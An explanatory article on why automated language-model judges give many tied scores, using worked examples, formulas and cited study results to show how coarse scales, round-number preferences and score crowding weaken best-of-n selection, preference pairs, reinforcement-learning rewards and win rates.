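# Coarse scores and ties in automated judges, and how they distort selection

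## What is an automated judge, and what do its scores decide?

An automated judge is a language model that assesses other models' answers. A developer prompts it with a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it replies with a score or a verdict. Some judges are ordinary chat models, and others are trained specifically for grading. Developers use judges mostly because requests like "write a travel blog post" have no answer key, and paying people to read thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

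*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge", after large language models (LLMs). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. The share using automated judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against people.

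People use an automated judge's scores to pick an answer, to train a model, or to report that one model beats another. The scores usually take few distinct values, so many answers tie. Something other than the judge then has to break the ties: a random draw, the order of the answers in a file, or an easily missed convention in the evaluation code.

### Four answers under six formats

Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes four answers, all of which correctly explain that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer A uses plain words and a good everyday comparison. Answer B uses plain words but has no comparison. Answer C has a comparison but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. Answer D is like B but rambles a little.

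Suppose that careful readers rate the quality of the four answers at 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. (These values come from an example in Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*; the answers and the verdicts below are only for illustration.) A quality measure used to check a judge is called a reference label. Reference labels can be human ratings, known correctness in mathematics, or the scores of a stronger model. They all approximate quality, some better than others.

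| Format | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Rubric total | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Pairwise comparison | 3 wins | 1 win, 1 tie | 1 win, 1 tie | no wins |
| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |

The top three rows of the table hold pointwise scores, meaning the judge grades each answer without seeing the others. Sorting these scores then ranks the answers, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes. Because the judge never sees B and C together, it can give them the same score.

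A rubric is a written list of criteria whose separate verdicts add up to one score. Here the rubric might award 5 points for mentioning the scattering of blue light, 3 for avoiding unexplained terms and 2 for an everyday comparison, and subtract 5 if the answer claims that the sky reflects the sea. A meets all the positive criteria and gets 10. B and D both meet only the first two and tie at 8. D's rambling doesn't lower its score because no criterion covers it.

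Real rubrics work much like this. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" items, each with a weight. For HealthBench, a test of health advice, physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the benchmark averages the resulting scores over conversations.

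In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and decides which is better. Zheng and colleagues' prompt lets it choose the first answer, the second answer, or a tie. Judges tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias, so careful users ask twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. That rule can produce many ties even when the judge never declares one. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases.

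To produce a ranking, the judge reads all the answers and puts them in order. Voting or a tournament can also turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. *EvoRS* (2026) treats picking a single winner as a special case of ranking in which only first place counts.

The output format can greatly affect how often the same judge produces ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges each score and rank text descriptions in a reinforcement-learning task. For the stronger judge, half of the pairs tied when ordered by its scores, but only 2.7% tied in its rankings.

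Whatever the format, the model writes its verdict one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then outputs one of them. The token that carries the verdict, such as "4" or "accept", is called the score token.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that users typically keep only the most likely score token and discard the other probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45, and gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.9. Both answers get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages would likely differ.

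### Ties, top ties and the tie rate

Two answers tie when the judge gives them equal scores or returns a tie verdict on the pair. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs that tie. A top tie is a prompt on which two or more answers share the highest score.

Two scoring formats can have the same tie rate when only one has a top tie. The four answers in the table make six pairs. The 1–5 ratings tie three of them (A with B, A with C, B with C), and the 0–100 scores also tie three (B with C, B with D, C with D), so both formats have a tie rate of 50%. But the ratings leave A, B and C tied for first, while the 0–100 scores put A alone at the top.

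With real judges, ties for the top score can be far more common than the share of tied pairs suggests. Landesberg studied a GPT-5 judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It scored on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. About 67% of pairs tied, and 99% of prompts had a tie for the top score.

The tie rate also depends on which pairs are counted. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) drew pairs at random from a pool of 15,406 answers to many different prompts, and on a 0–100 scale only 10% to 14% of those pairs tied, depending on the judge. Yet each prompt had about four answers, and on 40% to 47% of prompts at least two of them tied for the top score. If a judge used seven scores equally often and at random, which gives a tie rate of 14%, four answers would tie at the top only about 27% of the time. The gap suggests that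 answers to the same prompt get more similar scores than answers drawn from the whole pool, or that scores bunch near the top of the scale, and probably both. Either way, a low tie rate across a whole pool is weak evidence that ties will be rare when choosing among answers to one prompt.

Not every tie is a mistake. B and C differ by 0.01 in quality, so a judge that scores them equal loses almost nothing. Reference labels tie too. In Landesberg's data, they tied on 16% of pairs, compared with 67% for the judge. In the pool that Gondara and colleagues used, 28% of prompts had more than one best answer by the reference scores, compared with 40% to 47% by the judge scores. Genuine equality can therefore account for some of the ties, but not for most of Landesberg's.

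### What people do with the scores

**Best-of-n selection** means generating n answers to one prompt and keeping the one the judge scores highest. If several answers tie for the highest score, the scores don't determine which one the user receives. In the table, all four answers get the same accept-or-reject verdict, so a random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for A. The 1–5 ratings eliminate only D, and a random pick from the other three has an expected quality of 0.76. On the 0–100 scale, A alone has the highest score, so it is selected.

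A **preference pair** is a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, used to train a model to produce more answers like the first and fewer like the second. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the main applications of pairwise judging. If the judge rates the two answers equally, the tie doesn't determine which one to label as chosen. The developer can discard the pair and lose data, or assign the labels arbitrarily and train the model on a preference that did not come from the judge.

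A related method uses no rejected answer and fine-tunes only on the highest-scored answer to each prompt. When Gondara and colleagues did this with accept-or-reject verdicts, 77% to 78% of prompts had two or more answers tied for the highest score, so they picked most of the training examples at random from tied answers.

**Rewards in reinforcement learning** turn the score into a training signal: answers with a high reward become more likely. Rubrics have made this possible for tasks with no checkable answer, a development that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards with one another. In the notation of *EvoRubric* (2026), answer i with reward r_i receives the advantage

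Â_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

For the rubric totals 10, 8, 7 and 8, the advantages are roughly 1.6, −0.2, −1.1 and −0.2. Training therefore treats B and D exactly alike, regardless of any rambling. If all four totals were 8, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group about which answer is better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a version of this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the solution runs successfully. If the judge's score is constant within the group, it adds nothing to the ranking that the test already provides.

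A **win rate** compares whole models. It is the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent, and it depends on how ties are counted. A model with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties has a win rate of 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 57% if one leaves out the ties, and 40% if a tie counts as a loss. Zheng and colleagues define their average win rate both with and without ties.

Some evaluators use a formula that fixes how much a tie counts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the benchmark Arena-Hard, recodes each verdict as a number from −2 to 2, where positive values favour the model under test, and converts the average s into a score of 25s + 50. A tie is coded as 0, so it contributes 50, halfway between the worst verdict and the best.

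### One prompt against thousands

Ties do more damage to a ranking of answers to one prompt than to an average over many prompts. Suppose a judge accepts 62% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. If the verdicts are independent, the two models' answers to any single prompt get the same verdict about 52% of the time, and the judge then gives no basis for choosing between them. Each verdict carries little information, but over 5,000 prompts the four-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is clear which model scores better. Best-of-n selection doesn't benefit from this averaging, because it makes a separate choice for each prompt from a handful of scores, and a good verdict on one prompt doesn't correct a bad choice on another.

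Early evidence of this comes from machine translation. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT-4 to score single translations from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores for each translation system. When GPT-4 had no human translation for comparison, 60.5% of its scores were exactly 95. Yet no two systems had the same average, and the averages ranked pairs of systems the same way human experts did in 87.6% of cases, more than any rival metric that also worked without a human translation. GPT-4 did slightly worse than the best metrics on single translations, and Kocmi and Federmann suspected that frequent ties were part of the reason.

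Averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise from individual ties, which is why a judge can be adequate for a leaderboard and still be a poor guide to which of four answers to send to a user. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. And if a judge accepts every answer from both models, their averages also tie, and more prompts of the same kind won't separate them.

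### The judges of 2023

Automated judges became common in 2023, with much weaker models than today's. In June of that year, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. With ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures dropped to 66% and 63%. Automated judges owe much of their good reputation to the first pair of figures. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 gave more ties when it graded answers one at a time than when it compared them, but they recommended single grading for large evaluations because it needs fewer calls.

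Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) described the problem of ties in *G-Eval* in March 2023, before MT-Bench. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries and dialogue, using scales such as 1 to 5 for coherence. On some tasks, one digit, such as 3, usually dominated the scores. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly asked for decimals, which, Liu and colleagues wrote, "leads to many ties in evaluation scores". To get finer values, they proposed weighting the possible scores by their probabilities.

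## Why do judges give so many equal scores?

The ties that Liu and colleagues noticed in 2023 had at least two causes. The scale was short, and the judges relied heavily on one of its scores. A longer scale addresses the first cause but not necessarily the second. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by comparing the number of scores a judge can give with the number it effectively uses.

### Available levels and effective levels

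Suppose a judge gives score i to a share pᵢ of all answers. Two answers drawn at random both get score i with probability pᵢ², so the tie rate is the sum of these squares. The effective number of levels is one divided by that sum:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

A judge that uses all K levels of a scale equally often has D = K. Uneven use makes D smaller, so the tie rate can't fall below 1/K.

For example, suppose a judge gives a 5 to 40% of answers, a 4 to 40%, a 3 to 10%, a 2 to 5%, and a 1 to 5%. The tie rate is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.335, and D is about 3.0, so the judge ties about as often as one that uses three scores equally often. The tie rate on a five-level scale is at least 20%, and uneven use of the scores adds the other 13.5 percentage points.

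Counting distinct scores misses this unevenness. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 13 of 25 judges used all five points of a coherence scale and the other 12 used four. None of them gave everything the same score, but these counts barely constrain how often scores tie. On longer scales the count can mislead badly. Landesberg attributes the GPT-5 judge's ties for the top score, which occurred on 99% of prompts, to its roughly 20 distinct scores, but if a judge used 20 scores equally often and at random, at least two of four answers would share the top score on only about 10% of prompts. The GPT-5 judge tied 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the formula gives it about 1.5 effective levels.

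The number of distinct scores a judge uses also depends on how many answers it has scored. When Gondara and colleagues kept only a third of their pool, this number fell from 33–37 to about 28 on a 0–100 scale, while the effective number barely changed.

Some ties occur because the answers are identical, which has nothing to do with the scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) separates these ties from the rest. Its two datasets contained thousands of pairs of identical outputs. Among pairs that differed, the judge still tied 49% in one dataset and 38% in the other. When the outputs' measured similarity to the correct table differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it still tied 42% and 24%.

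### One pool of answers, five formats

Gondara and colleagues separated the effect of the format from that of the judge by having every judge score the same answers in every format. They used 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from several models. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

Three of the formats were pointwise, and their prompts differed only in the last instruction, which was to accept or reject the answer, rate it from 1 to 5, or score it from 0 to 100. In the fourth, the judge compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt and chose among five verdicts, from much better to much worse. In the fifth, a tournament, the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt, and an answer's score was its average win probability, calculated from the verdicts. The judges wrote no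 reasoning and always output their most likely token.

The ranges below cover the three judges. The tie rate is for pairs drawn from the whole pool.

| Format | Lowest possible tie rate | Tie rate | Effective levels | Prompts with a top tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 20% | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 1% | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
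| Comparison with a fixed answer | 20% | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament | not fixed | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% |

The shortage of levels explains most of the ties on the two short pointwise scales, but almost none on the 0–100 scale. The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels. The tournament had the fewest ties, though its scores partly reflected the order in which the judge saw the answers.

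Gondara and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in tie rate across all 15 pairings of three judges with five formats. The format accounted for 97.0% of the variation, the judge for 0.4%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 2.6%.

The 97% is partly true by construction. A judge that can only accept or reject must tie on at least half of pairs, while the minimum on a 0–100 scale is about 1%, so tie rates will usually differ greatly between these formats, whoever the judge is. Gondara and colleagues point this out and repeat the calculation after subtracting the minimum from each tie rate. The format's share then drops to 54%, and the share of the particular combination of judge and format rises to 41%. The length of the scale therefore sets the minimum tie rate, but how far a judge exceeds it depends heavily on how that judge uses that scale.

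Three judges are also too few to show that the choice of judge hardly matters. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge scored a similar number of answers per prompt on the same 0–100 range, yet it produced top ties about twice as often. The prompts and answers differed too, so we can't tell from the two studies what caused the difference. But the format alone didn't determine the rate of top ties.

### Round numbers and other favourites

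Judges scoring from 0 to 100 mostly choose multiples of five. In the five-format study, these made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. Each of the three judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values.

Rounding alone doesn't produce a tie rate of 10% to 14%. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, and a judge that used them all equally would tie on less than 5% of pairs. Judges tie more often than that mainly because they favour a few of these scores. DeepSeek gave 70% of answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65, and those four scores must account for at least 12 percentage points of its 14% tie rate. Nemotron used multiples of five least often but still tied more often than Qwen.

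Automated judges have favoured round numbers since at least 2024. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. People round in the same way, but the paper leaves open how models might pick up the habit from human text. In *CBEval* (2024), models grading student essays out of 100 favoured multiples of five, and 65 was the most common grade.

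Models give some numbers more often than others even when there is no answer to grade. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asked five models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus (a model trained for grading) tended to give the highest scores, Gemma tended to give scores at both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to give 1. So answer quality can't fully explain why a judge gives some scores more often than others. These tendencies changed considerably when the prompt also described the grading task, so a tendency measured on one task may not carry over to another.

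A judge may keep favouring certain numbers even when they fit the scale badly. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and then tested further unusual ranges. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, so at least 62% of random pairs must have tied at the top score. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of its scores were exactly 7.0 rather than the maximum, although 7.0 converts to 80 out of 100. A preference for round numbers doesn't fully explain this, because on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 the most common score was 4.6.

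Kim and colleagues largely corrected the mismatch on some benchmarks by telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. This instruction makes scores from different scales easier to compare, but it can increase ties. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 95.4% of answers then got the maximum score of 7.2, so at least 91% of random pairs tied. Many of those ties may be right, since two correct solutions to a problem with a definite answer can deserve the same score.

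### Crowding near the top

Ties also become common when a judge gives nearly every answer a high score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges, three of them trained for grading. They used 5,000 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, and collected ten scores per answer on a 1–5 scale and on a 1–10 scale. On the 1–10 scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and the Selene-1 judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good in isolation when the judge has no reference answer to compare them with.

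The chosen and rejected answers tied 43% to 69% of the time on the 1–5 scale and 23% to 48% of the time on the 1–10 scale, depending on the judge. These rates are the difference between agreement with ties counted as correct and agreement with ties counted as wrong. Every judge gave fewer ties on the longer scale, but still far more than the 10% minimum for ten levels.

The scores were also unstable. Girrbach and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, so the model chose its tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%.

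Variation in a judge's scores between runs can hide ties. Suppose two answers have the same most frequent score, and each gets it in 75% of runs. If the runs are independent, the answers can get different scores up to 44% of the time. A low tie rate among sampled scores may therefore partly reflect noise rather than finer judgments of quality.

High scores might simply mean that the answers are good. Kim and colleagues' figures don't rule this out, because GPT-5-mini graded its own answers. Comparisons with human labels are more informative. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how relevant text passages were to search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors did and only 5% to 12% lower. They seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top score. More often they rated it somewhat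 relevant, which tied it with passages that deserved that label.

Model families also differ in how much their scores crowd near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by models, five of which were wrong. Judges scored each solution from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for completely correct and rigorous solutions. Two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. Two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, scored most solutions near 10, although half were wrong.

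Crowded scores can still contain useful information when averaged over enough runs. Son and colleagues averaged 64 runs of each judge and checked how often correct solutions scored above wrong ones, counting a tie as half. On these problems, the larger Qwen3 judge, whose individual scores were crowded near the top, reached 69%, close to the 71% of the larger GPT-OSS judge, whose scores were spread out.

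Scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines clinical scoring, where the concern is that judges avoid both extremes. The position of the cluster hardly affects the number of ties. If a judge gives 60% of answers the same score, at least 36% of random pairs will tie, whether that score is 3 or 5 out of 5.

### Keeping only the likeliest score

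Some ties appear only because users discard the judge's probabilities, as in the earlier example of two answers that both got a 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally describes how taking the most likely score maps many different probability distributions to the same number, which makes it impossible to recover their differences from the score.

Systems that output a decimal directly avoid this step. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 pointwise evaluators of research ideas. Language models limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. General reward models, which are trained to output a number instead of text, tied far less often. Fewer ties alone don't make their orderings better, because a difference in the third decimal place can be noise.

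Wang and colleagues tested how much the method of extracting a score from the judge's output matters. They had GPT-4o score pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. GPT-4o used a 1–9 scale and then a 1–99 scale, without writing any reasoning first. They took either the most likely score or the probability-weighted average, rounded to the nearest whole number so that both methods could give the same set of scores.

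| Judge and rule | Tie rate, 1–9 scale | Tie rate, 1–99 scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, likeliest score | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, rounded average | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, likeliest score | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rounded average | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on the scale with eleven times as many levels. Its preference for round numbers probably explains much of this. In a related test on the 1–99 scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, but each number adjacent to a multiple of five only 0.002. The most likely score therefore usually lands on a multiple of five, while an average can fall anywhere in between. Llama's most likely scores tied less often on the longer scale, so adding levels can reduce ties somewhat even without averaging.

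The probabilities are less useful when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score for every answer, because the average is then close to that score. Two answers may still have slightly different averages, but the higher average may not belong to the better answer. Yu and colleagues' four models gave their chosen label an average probability of 87% to 99% even on passages they had misclassified.

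### What reasoning does to the spread

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that this concentrates the probabilities on fewer scores. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

Before writing an explanation, a judge might give a 6 and an 8 similar probabilities. If it then writes that the answer is accurate but leaves out an important step, a 6 becomes much more likely. A different explanation could just as easily have led to an 8, but the probabilities at the score token depend on the explanation the judge happened to write and no longer show the earlier uncertainty.

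In these tests, the printed scores tied less often when the judge reasoned before scoring. For GPT-4o's most likely score, the tie rate fell from 17% to 13% on the 1–9 scale and from 20% to 9% on the 1–99 scale. Llama's tie rates also fell. This is possibly because the judge writes different explanations for different answers, and these lead to different scores. However, reasoning also removes some of the information in the score probabilities that could have separated the answers that still tie.

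These results come from models released in 2024 that wrote a brief explanation before scoring. They don't show what happens when a current model reasons at length, and fewer ties don't necessarily mean more accurate scores.

### Why rubric ties grow as answers improve

A rubric adds up many separate verdicts, so it might seem to avoid the problem of too few levels. Often it doesn't. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and each answer passes each criterion independently with probability p. The total runs from 0 to 5, and the probability of a total of k is

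P(k) = C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k criteria the answer passes. At p = 0.8, 33% of answers get a 5, 41% get a 4, 20% get a 3 and 6% get less. Squaring the exact probabilities and adding them up gives a tie rate of 32%.

| Chance of passing each criterion | Tie rate | Effective levels | Top tie among four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 4.1 | 39% |
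| 0.80 | 32% | 3.1 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 64% | 1.6 | 96% |

Every row uses the same rubric and judge, and only the answers improve. As they do, more of them receive the maximum total. A rubric that separated last year's answers well may therefore give most of a stronger model's answers the same score.

The kind of tie also changes as p rises. At p = 0.8, the two answers in just over half of the tied pairs passed different criteria but got the same total. Giving the criteria unequal weights would separate many of these pairs. At p = 0.95, pairs in which both answers pass every criterion account for 60 percentage points of the 64% tie rate. Unequal weights can't separate those pairs, but a new or stricter criterion could.

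Real rubrics are often longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of rubrics for 65 research questions, with an average of 14.3 yes-or-no criteria per question. About 35% of the criteria have a weight of 1, 51% a weight of 2 and 14% a weight of 3. Under the same assumptions, a rubric with 14 criteria in roughly those proportions would produce ties about 10% of the time at p = 0.8 and about 30% of the time at p = 0.95. In most of the ties at p = 0.95, both answers would have a perfect total. More criteria and unequal weights make ties much less common, but the tie rate still rises as the answers improve.

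The assumption of independence also affects the number of ties. Fewer answers tie when their quality varies widely, because their totals spread out, but more tie when they share the same strengths and weaknesses, which is likely when one model writes them all. In the extreme case, every answer passes the same four criteria and fails the fifth, so every pair ties even though the average pass rate is still 0.8.

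## What do ties cost when picking the best of n answers?

When several answers share the highest score and the developer picks one at random, the expected quality is the average of the tied group. The expected loss from the tie is the difference between the quality of the best answer in the group and that average. In the blue-sky example, the 1–5 ratings tied A with B and C, which were much worse, so a random pick lost most of A's lead on average.

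Recovery measures how much of the possible gain a judge delivers:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average quality over all prompts. In the example, a random pick has an expected quality of 0.74, the best answer has 0.90, and the 1–5 ratings lead to 0.76, so their recovery is about 13%. The accept-or-reject verdicts have a recovery of 0%, and the 0–100 scores have 100%. A judge that prefers worse answers has a negative recovery.

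### A perfect judge with only two verdicts

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes, so that any loss in the quality of the chosen answer comes from ties alone. The answers' qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The judge accepts every answer with a quality of at least t and rejects the rest. The developer picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all n if the judge rejects everything.

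All n answers fall below the threshold with probability tⁿ, and a random pick then has an average quality of t/2. Otherwise the pick comes from the accepted answers, which average (1 + t)/2. The expected quality is

(1 − tⁿ)(1 + t)/2 + tⁿ · t/2 = (1 + t − tⁿ)/2.

Perfect selection gives n/(n + 1) and random selection gives 1/2, so

recovery = (t − tⁿ)(n + 1)/(n − 1).

| Threshold t | Share of answers accepted | Recovery, n = 4 | Recovery, n = 16 |
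|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 73% | 57% |
| 0.63 | 37% | 79% | 71% |
| 0.83 | 17% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 41% | 81% |

If at least one answer passes the threshold t, the judge's pick has an average quality of (1 + t)/2, however many answers the model wrote. At t = 0.5, that is 0.75. Going from 4 answers to 16 then raises the average quality of the pick only from 0.72 to 0.75, while that of the best available answer rises from 0.80 to 0.94.

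A stricter threshold raises the ceiling because the accepted answers are better. If it is too strict, the judge often rejects every answer and the pick is random again. The best compromise is t = n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.63 for 4 answers and 0.83 for 16, so a judge with only two verdicts should become stricter as the number of answers grows. Judges that give nearly everything a high score in effect set a low threshold, so their results are near the top row of the table.

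The tie rate doesn't show this difference. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 both tie 82% of pairs, but with 16 answers the 0.1 threshold recovers 11% of the possible gain and the 0.9 threshold recovers 81%. This is because the lenient judge (0.1) mostly ties answers that could still be selected, while the strict judge (0.9) mostly ties answers it has already ruled out.

A short scale doesn't necessarily lose much of the gain either. If the same perfect judge uses five scores, each covering a fifth of the quality range, it has a top tie on 36% of prompts with four answers but still recovers 96% of the possible gain. If it instead gives the top score to the best 90% of answers and uses the other four scores for the remaining 10%, recovery drops back to 17%. At least one of the four answers then almost always gets the top score, so the lower scores rarely affect which answer is picked.

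### A judge that recovered a fifth of the gain

Real judges make mistakes as well as ties, and Landesberg measured the combined effect for the judge that tied 67% of pairs. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two with identical instructions and a third with different instructions, and the larger Llama-405B wrote the fourth. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, without explaining its scores. A random draw settled ties for the top score.

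The judge's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from a random pick. Other figures in the study imply that a random pick scored about 0.76 on the reference scale, the judge's pick about 0.78 and the best answer about 0.85, so the judge improved on a random pick by only about 0.02.

Recovery depends on the candidates as well as the judge. The data also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, and when Landesberg added those answers to the candidates, recovery rose to 67.2%. Just avoiding a terrible answer is a large improvement over picking at random, and even a judge that often ties can avoid one.

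Landesberg then compared five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts. In the table below, the within-prompt correlation measures how closely a judge's scores follow the reference labels among answers to the same prompt.

| Judge | Tie rate | Correct on untied pairs | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
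| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Four of the five judges tied on 55% to 61% of pairs, yet they recovered from 19% to 48% of the possible gain. Claude Sonnet 4 tied more often than Gemini-2.5-flash and recovered twice as much. A judge can therefore tie on most pairs and still recover nearly half of the gain, provided it is usually right when it scores two answers differently.

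Landesberg also estimated the tie-aware accuracy a judge needs to reach a given recovery with four answers. Tie-aware accuracy is the share of pairs the judge orders correctly, counting each tie as half correct.

| Target recovery | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-aware accuracy needed | 54% | 60% | 69% | 76% |
| Within-prompt correlation needed | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

These requirements are probably too low, at least for the two lower targets. The main judge's tie-aware accuracy of 55.2% and within-prompt correlation of 0.27 both exceed the table's requirements for 25% recovery, but the judge reached only 21.0%. GPT-4.1-mini likewise fell short of 50% recovery with a correlation of 0.47. The table is more useful for showing that small differences in accuracy can greatly change the result of selection.

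### Problems with the study

In ordinary best-of-n selection, one model writes all the candidates. Landesberg's main data only approximate this, since three of the four answers came from one model, and two of those from identical instructions. In a small pilot closer to ordinary use, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The judge tied 69.4% of pairs, picked the best answer 27.4% of the time and recovered just 2.2%. But with only 24 prompts, the share of correct picks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the pilot can't show whether the judge was useless or moderately helpful.

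The origin of the reference labels is a bigger problem. Landesberg took them from the stored scores of an earlier evaluation project, apparently the one that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes. That project used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five sources of answers, including a near-copy of another source and a deliberately unhelpful one. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, and its cheap judge was GPT-4.1-nano. If the stored labels are those reference scores, the 21.0% measures agreement with GPT-5, not with the people who vote on Chatbot Arena.

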